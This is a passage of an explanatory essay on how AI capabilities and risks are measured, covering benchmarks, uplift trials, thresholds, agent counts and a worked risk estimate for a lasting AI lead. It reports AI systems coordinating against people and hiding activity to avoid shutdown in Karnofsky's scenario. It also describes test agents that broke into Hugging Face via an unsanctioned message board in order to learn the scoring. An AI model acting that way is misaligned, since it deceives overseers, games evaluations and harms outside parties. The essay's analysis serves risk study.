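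A win rate is easy to understand, and it includes a baseline of people who know the job. But it shows only which work was better, not by how much. An AI that was slightly better every time would score 100%, and so would one that tied every time. A win rate is also a poor measure of rare disasters, because a report with one ruinous error counts as a single loss, the same as a report with dull prose. And OpenAI supplied the instructions and files for each task in advance, so the comparison didn't test whether the AI could find out what the client wanted.

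The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture and video games. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 6 projects, or 2.5%.

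In the autumn of 2025, the best AI was nearly level with experts on GDPval, but it failed 39 times out of 40 on a test of freelance projects. Both were careful tests of professional work, yet their results differed by a factor of nineteen. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, while many freelance projects require an agent to produce and inspect video, sound or three-dimensional models. Models have improved a great deal since then, and neither result describes the systems of late 2026, but anyone who claims that AI matches professionals still has to specify which work they mean.

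### Trials with and without AI

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI than without it. Researchers measure it by randomly choosing who gets the AI, as in a drug trial. For misuse, uplift is often a better measure than the AI's score alone, because the worry is what a person could do with the AI's help.

In METR's best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

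The developers used AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is poor evidence about AI today. They also misjudged their own speed, which is more worrying because companies still ask staff how much AI helps them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also found no significant benefit from AI. In the study, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory procedures with either an AI or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual procedures, so a modest benefit is still possible. By then AI models could outscore most specialists on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, so a forecaster relying on those scores would have expected a much larger benefit.

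These trials are getting harder to run. By early 2026 METR was struggling to recruit developers who would agree to do half their tasks without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so a trial of those who remain will underestimate the benefit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets round this by comparing two models. The pilot gave participants eight hours to make the same training script run faster, and randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design measures progress from one model to the next, but without an AI-free group it can't show how far either model is ahead of an unaided person. The pilot also used only one task, of a kind that suits AI because the result can be scored by timing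 the script.

Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. If coding takes a share s of the time and AI makes it k times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes half the time on a job and becomes ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would only double the speed. A commenter on an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa similarly argued that an AI company's code output could at most double if the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck. A much larger rise in output would mean either that people do less of the other work per line of code or that the extra code is worth less, and counting lines can't show which.

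### Persuasion and forecasting

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They then compare the average change with that of people who had no such conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points.

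That figure doesn't measure a capability advantage over people, because the comparison is with no persuasion at all. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about 68% of the time and the human persuaders' advice about 60% of the time. The lead of about eight points is real but modest, though the model is now more than two years old.

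An average can also hide what matters for risk. Opinions could shift by an average of 16 points because everyone moves a little, or because one person in six swings from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Either result would help a politician, but an AI that needed help from one insider would benefit much more from the second. The participants in these studies also had no colleagues warning them that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them.

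Forecasting has a cleaner measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

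How much a gap of 0.02 matters depends on how much of the future anyone could have predicted. If the best possible score on those questions was zero, the model's error was about a quarter larger than the superforecasters'. If it was 0.07, the model had nearly three times as much avoidable error as they did. If this floor is high, even a superintelligence would beat superforecasters by only a little, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Pretraining loss also has an unknown floor.

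Forecasting is also only part of strategy. A strategist predicts what would happen under each of several plans and then picks one, so nobody finds out how accurate the predictions about the other plans were.

### From measurements to thresholds

AI companies use measurements like these in their safety frameworks. A company picks a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and commits to having certain safeguards ready when a model reaches it. The table compares two companies' thresholds for AI research with the wording of a proposed US law, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. The wording comes from their summary of the law.

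| Source | Threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Past rate of progress |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| The same, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time | Progress in 2024 |
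| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, first definition | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Unspecified humans |
| The same, second definition | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | None |

Both companies express the danger as a rate of progress, which has a unit, but they set different thresholds. Doubling the speed of research would reach Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold speed-up.

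Even a numerical threshold can leave room for argument. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put its models below the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The best guess falls exactly on the threshold, and the range covers both sides of it.

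The wording then matters a lot. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, just short of two. But earlier versions of Anthropic's policy took the average progress of 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, and if progress was already faster than that by 2025, doubling that pace would easily exceed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

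The evidence for these decisions has often been weaker than that. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty estimating their own uplift. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had ten working days and five tasks. METR said it was not checking whether the model complied with any threshold.

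The Act's first definition is weak in a different way, because it doesn't specify which humans, which domains or how broad a range. A prosecutor and a developer could therefore both cite sound measurements against each other. The prosecutor could cite GDPval, where GPT-5.4 matched or beat experienced professionals 83% of the time across 44 occupations, and argue that the law bans a model released in March 2026. The developer could answer with OpenAI's real research tasks, where agents fail more than half the time at anything over two hours. The definition does improve on many company tests in one respect. It covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the standard, so it doesn't depend on testers having already got the best performance out of the system.

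The Act would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, which are meant to appear before the danger does, as a research speed-up might. This is closer to what the companies do. To enforce such a ban, a regulator would need a set of tasks, a human baseline and a success rate for each trait, as METR does for a time horizon. The second definition, the ability to disempower humanity, directly describes the harm that people fear, but nobody can safely test for it. A regulator would have to infer that ability from hacking, persuasion, research and the other skills on Bostrom's list, and would need a theory of how they combine.

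## Measuring an advantage in speed, numbers and cost

Two AI systems with identical test scores can get very different amounts done if one runs as a single copy and the other as a million. Such advantages are easier to measure than intelligence. Working speed, number of copies running at once, cost per completed task, computing power and share of all research effort are ratio scales. Each has a unit and a true zero, so a comparison such as "ten times as many copies" has a definite meaning.

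Most of these quantities measure inputs to the work, but a risk estimate depends on the results. A large number of machines, for example, poses no threat if they can only do arithmetic.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. He supposed that AI systems with roughly human research and planning abilities had for some reason joined forces against humanity, and considered whether they could win. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack our civilisation over the internet. Such a population could be dangerous even if its people were no cleverer than we are.

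The size of the population comes from the gap between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that one copy would then need 10^14 FLOP per second:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years

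The computing power used to create the first human-level system could also run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over 1,000 times Google's staff and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to reach billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less.

The total measures the amount of work, not the number of copies running at once. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 1.3 billion copies at once for the next three months. The total depends only on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run a copy. If a copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, Cotra's central estimate, the total falls to 32 million years.

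Karnofsky argued that people might not be able to stop the AIs by switching off the servers, because the AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or could make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. He also thought that having AI spread across many companies and governments, so that no single system could dominate, wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other.

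Coordination is therefore the premise that matters most. Katja Grace argued that only the thinking that serves the AIs' own goals counts, and Karnofsky assumed that all of their thinking would. There is now some evidence on whether AIs coordinate without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The incident makes Karnofsky's assumption harder to dismiss, though it fell far short of a plan to overthrow humanity.

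### How many agents the world's chips can run

Karnofsky had to guess what a copy would cost to run, but Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, could base their estimate of the number of agents on real hardware. Fast memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip, so they used projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

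With today's best models, these agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour work week, so this would take roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an upper bound.

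Karnofsky's scenario had several hundred million AI copies in about 2036. Li and Bye's estimate suggests the world could have the hardware to run a similar number by the end of 2027, or somewhat later if data centres take longer to build. But Karnofsky's copies could do anything a person can do from a computer, which today's agents can't. His copies also all came from one developer, while Li and Bye counted the whole world's chips.

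Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while total peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent requires keeping a long record of its work in memory, so capacity depends on a chip's memory as well as its arithmetic speed, and the newest chips are much better at both.

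The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. It also mentions a test on a real model in which Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved only about half its calculated output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because going from Nvidia's older H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, but the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2.

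The number of copies of a model that a fixed set of chips can run depends on what the copies are doing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, all running the same model. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each included 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per user, that is about 570 million simultaneous sessions with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer one.

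According to the hardware site Wccftech, Nvidia counts 57.5 agents on a GB300 and 1.4 on an H200, a 41-fold improvement, whereas Epoch AI calculated an eightfold one. So "number of copies" has a unit, but a forecaster who quotes it also has to specify the model and the workload.

### What an hour of AI work is worth

To compare copies with people, one also needs an exchange rate between their work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows how much depends on it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, and considered several ways to convert OpenAI's output or computing power into workers:

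| What counts as one worker's day | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, based on how fast people think | 80 million |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens, based on what GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The computing of one human brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. All these figures apply only to tasks the AI can do.

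A famous result from 2026 has the same problem. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 hours / 2,000 hours a year = 440 working years

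The 440-year figure assumes that an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a mathematician's. If it equals only six minutes of a mathematician's work, the total is 44 years, and if it equals ten hours, the total is 4,400. We can't tell from the proof which figure is right, because no person had solved the problem and there is no human time to compare it with.

It also matters whether the work is done in sequence or in parallel. A mathematician with 440 years could keep building on what they had learned in earlier years, while the agents had only 88 hours from start to finish. A closer human equivalent would be 10,000 mathematicians working for a little over two weeks, and they would probably duplicate a lot of each other's work.

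Large numbers help most when a problem needs one lucky attempt. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, the same number of attempts has only about a 1% chance of producing one. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so their attempts aren't really independent.

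The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, and a hacker knows when a break-in has worked. A general with a million battle plans still has to work out which one is best. An advantage in numbers should therefore help an AI more with hacking than with military strategy.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly make work faster, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes an experiment by NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, because smaller groups had too little evidence and larger ones split into opposing camps.

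Guessing flags is very different from research, and the Navier–Stokes proof is a strong example of a large group succeeding at something hard. But nobody knows whether the proof required all 10,000 agents. A hundred agents might also have found it, though they would have needed about a year to work the same number of hours.

### The cost and speed of a finished task

Cost seems easier to compare, because people and AI companies both charge in dollars. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10 when an engineer would take an hour and earn $50 to $100. But the AI sometimes fails, and someone may have to check its work:

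cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

Suppose an attempt costs $5, checking it takes $25 of an engineer's time, and half the attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $60 on average, which saves little or nothing.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In the example, a 13-fold drop would cut the cost of an attempt from $5 to about 38 cents, but the completed task, including checking, would still cost about $51. If checking were free, the cost of the completed task would fall from $10 to 77 cents. Checking is nearly free in many attacks on computer networks, so cheaper AI may help criminals sooner than it helps companies that have to check everything.

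Speed is similarly complicated, because an AI can produce tokens faster than a person thinks and still take longer to finish a task. Epoch AI's figure for human thought, 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, is about 8 tokens a second, so an AI that writes 35 tokens a second is about four times as fast. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, that would take between 48 minutes and 8 hours.

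### Amdahl's law

An AI that finishes its own tasks quickly may still have to wait for something else. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on how much speeding up one part of a project can speed up the whole. It applies to coding and to any other kind of work. If AI speeds up 70% of a project tenfold, the whole project goes 2.7 times as fast. If it speeds up the same 70% a thousandfold, the project goes only 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30% takes as long as before.

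| Share sped up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if it goes 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a real example of such a delay. A key American meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Faster thinking in the laboratory would not have shortened that delay.

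People usually reply that AI could also remove the bottlenecks. The law treats the share of the work that AI speeds up as fixed, but an AI might replace some experiments with simulations, choose the others better so that researchers need fewer, or control robots that run them overnight. With a tenfold speed-up, raising the share from 70% to 99% takes the project from 2.7 to 9.2 times its original pace, a much bigger gain than making the original 70% go a thousand times as fast. Many copies could also work on many projects at once, even if no single project finished much sooner.

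This reply is right about the formula, but the last few per cent may be the hardest to remove. Cells take time to grow, and a trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner. The kind of delay also matters for risk. An AI trying to seize power wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval, so legal bottlenecks would slow it much less than they slow a drug company, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

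### How much AI speeds up AI research

A speed-up could matter most in AI research, where it might lead to further speed-ups. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

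Anthropic measured AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

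Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The levels are also ordinal, so the jump from 1% to 26% doesn't show that Claude became 26 times as useful. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to that level.

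The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work overall. If Claude had made the 26% of work it led instantaneous and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. METR's best guess for Anthropic was a twofold speed-up in a year, mostly because of AI. If that is roughly right, much of the gain must come from work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead.

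Spending on agents is an even less direct measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If that continued for a year, their use would grow about 4,000-fold. Nobody thinks OpenAI's research is speeding up nearly that fast.

### Adding AI effort to human effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, use growth rates to argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They calculate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, and expect this to continue until AI surpasses human abilities and perhaps beyond.

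If human effort grows by 4% a year, 500 times that rate is 2,000%, which means that AI effort becomes 21 times as large every year. Suppose AI now contributes 1% as much as people do, and that one can simply add the two:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 4.41 | 5.49 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 92.6 | 93.7 |

For most of the first two years AI hardly seems to matter, and a year later it does nearly all the research.

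The assumed growth rate is high but not absurd. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, so AI models would have to become about 4.6 times as efficient each year to account for the rest of the growth. The 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a given performance is consistent with that, although part of the fall comes from better chips. The assumption becomes less reliable if growth in chip capacity slows, as Epoch AI expects.

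The exchange rate between AI and human hours has little effect on the conclusion. If AI work is worth only a hundredth of what the table assumes, 21-fold annual growth makes up the difference in about 18 months. If the only objection is that an AI's hour is worth less than a person's, the conclusion still holds, but at a later date.

Whether the two kinds of effort can be added is a more serious question. Addition treats them as interchangeable, so that enough AI thinking can make up for a shortage of anything else. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and AI multiplies the thinking by 100 while the experiments stay the same. The resulting pace depends on how the two combine:

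| How thinking and experiments combine | Calculation | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking can fully replace experiments | (100 + 1) / 2 | 50.5 times |
| Thinking can partly replace experiments | √(100 × 1) | 10 times |
| Every experiment is still necessary (Amdahl's law) | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) | 2.0 times |

Anthropic's figures provide a rough test of whether an agent-hour adds as much to research as a human hour. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they worked around the clock, they put in as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that all the leading AI developers together had about 10,000 employees, including people who weren't researchers. If agent-hours and human hours counted equally, Anthropic's research would therefore have been going more than ten times as fast, but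 METR's best guess is about twice as fast.

This comparison is crude, because the company has grown, agents may spend time waiting, and doubling the effort may not double the progress. It also can't distinguish a low exchange rate from a real bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. But it is evidence against adding up hours as though they were all alike.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast could still hold under partial replacement. In the middle row, a hundredfold increase in thinking is enough for the tenfold pace they predict, and 21-fold annual growth would produce that increase about a year and a half after AI matched human effort. In the last row, the pace can never exceed twice the original, however many copies are running.

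They accept that progress would be uneven, with the fastest gains in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower gains in particle physics and drug development. Finding weaknesses in software mostly takes thought and cheap tests, so a large population of AI agents could speed it up greatly. Developing a new physical weapon also requires materials, factories and trials, and the agents might spend much of their time waiting for them.

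## Building a risk estimate from concrete advantages

Estimating the probability that an AI causes harm requires more than measuring its skill, speed and number of copies. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace turn measurements into a probability using probabilistic risk assessment. They describe how an accident could happen, estimate the chance of each step, and combine the chances. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies this method to AI.

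One example is whether a developer could turn a modest lead in AI research into a lasting lead over all its rivals. The probabilities are illustrative, and readers can replace any of them.

### Naming the harm and the date

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a common belief that whoever first builds AI that can do AI research, even if only slightly ahead of others, will have an insurmountable lead. Bostrom calls the position this could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely.

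A forecaster needs a more exact criterion than "insurmountable". A lead could count as insurmountable if one developer's best AI stays ahead of every rival's by at least two years of progress at the 2026 pace, for three consecutive years ending no later than 2035.

The definition measures a lead at a fixed pace of progress because the lead can grow while the delay between developers stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. If AI research sped up tenfold, a developer four months ahead would be ahead by 40 months of progress at the 2026 pace. But if progress then hit a limit, its rivals could catch up in four months, so the definition also requires the lead to last.

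A lasting lead would not necessarily hurt anyone. The harm in this example is that the leading developer, or an AI it has lost control of, becomes able to overcome resistance from every government and company. The conversion step, in which a lasting lead brings that power, needs its own estimate.

### Listing the required tasks

Fault tree analysis starts from an outcome and works backward to what must happen first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe several ways a leader could lose its lead: rivals might catch up through their own research, steal or copy its models, or sabotage its data centres. To keep the lead, then, the developer has to do three things:

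1. Speed up its research enough to open the gap.
2. Stop rivals from stealing or copying its models.
3. Keep working despite sabotage or attack.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, advise leaving out steps that help but aren't necessary, and not counting the same failure twice. For example, raising money doesn't belong on this list if a shortage of money would already show up as slow research. Smaller steps are easier to match with tests, but each expert may imagine a different way of completing them, so the combined estimate may not describe a coherent scenario.

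The harm being estimated limits which tasks belong on the list, so choosing them is less arbitrary than choosing benchmarks for a capability index. Strong mathematics can offset poor security in a model's index score, but it can't make up for a stolen model in this example. A reader who thinks the list is wrong can also identify the task that should be removed.

The objection is stronger when someone has to choose a test for each task. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) relied on two hacking benchmarks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They found that experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers rose more steeply with difficulty on one benchmark than on the other, but couldn't establish why. They also used the benchmarks for steps such as deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests.

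### Fixing the baseline and the gap

The leader's rivals have AI too, so its advantage should be measured against an organisation with slightly older models. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI can do expert-level research at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. That would be an enormous advantage over people, but a rival with as many chips and similar models would have it too.

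It is easy to leave defenders' use of AI out of a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues did not model it in detail in their cyberattack estimates because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. In this example, the leader is defending against theft and sabotage, so leaving out its defensive use of AI would understate its chances.

| Required task | Evidence about the gap | Illustrative chance |
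|---|---|---|
| Speed up research | AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies | 60% |
| Prevent theft and copying | AI companies' security was at level 2 or 3 out of 5 in 2025 | 50% |
| Survive sabotage | Hardly any direct evidence | 40% |

For the first task, Chan and colleagues discuss r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1. Estimates of r from historical data on three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

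Other bottlenecks might well slow research. Chan and colleagues list shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, tasks that AI can't yet do, and training runs that can take three months. Also, r describes how fast research could go, whereas a lead depends on the difference between developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catching up may be easier than staying ahead, partly because a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs.

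*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI don't last, and reports that the gap between American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This is weak evidence, because the gap between two models has to shrink as both approach 100%. The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones is a more informative measure.

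The security levels come from a scale on which a company at level 5 can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that a company could reach level 4 or 5 through a few months of quick fixes. An estimate of a 50% chance of preventing theft therefore depends on the leader starting early or its AI helping a great deal.

### Turning test results into probabilities

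Test scores alone don't determine any of these percentages. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls capability scores proxies for hazard, because they leave out factors such as who is using the AI and against whom. Researchers usually rely on expert judgment to turn scores into probabilities. Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI can do, and then to estimate the probability that an attacker with that AI would complete a given step. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating test score to probability.

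Their cyberattack study used this method to estimate expected annual damage:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In seven of nine kinds of attack, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, and an AI model playing five different experts supplied them for all nine kinds. For the kind that both estimated, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the AI's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

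Multiplying the formula's three quantities makes such differences much larger. If all three are 70% lower, the expected damage is about 37 times lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, which seems right, but the formula helps people find which quantity they disagree about.

Researchers have made similar estimates for biological risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) combines historical cases with expert judgment and forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before and after they learned the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab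 Skill Uplift*).

| Source | Assumed capability | Harm | Change in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a dangerous virus | Epidemic caused by a lone terrorist | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% to 1.5% |
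| Parry and colleagues | AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% to 0.7% |

OpenAI's o3 met the condition in the second row almost at once, matching the virologists in April 2025, although most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030. Parry and colleagues' survey began after that, but its median forecast was still 0.3%, below the roughly 1.5% that the earlier forecasts might have suggested. The median fell to 0.2% when participants learned that AI had given the novices no significant benefit.

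The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so their answers don't necessarily conflict. But the written test may have seemed more important before an AI passed it. A risk estimate should give more weight to a trial of uplift than to the written test.

The risk from an AI depends on how it tends to behave as well as what it can do. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several risk factors into one score for how close a model is to loss of control. In simulations, this score correlated with actual failures at 0.57. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capabilities, but loss of control happened more often with Gemini. This supports measuring behavior separately from capabilities, though the score isn't a probability and the failures happened in contained test environments.

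### Stating the conversion step

A leader that has completed all three tasks and has its lasting lead might still be unable to make anyone obey. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They also argue that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the opposing view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones. Better software doesn't make it possible to build those quickly, and rivals may still have nuclear weapons.

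They also argue that very rapid progress makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country or company would have the advantage. That is a good argument against racing for the lead, but it doesn't lower the estimate here, because the harm being estimated includes harm caused by an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

For illustration, assume the conversion step has a 25% chance, with a plausible range of 10% to 60%. No measurement supports these figures. The step is listed on its own line so that readers can change its probability without changing anything else. A reader who expects military power to depend on factories can use 10%, and one who expects it to depend on software can use 60%.

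### Combining the three tasks

If success on each task has no effect on the others, the chance of completing all three is the product:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%

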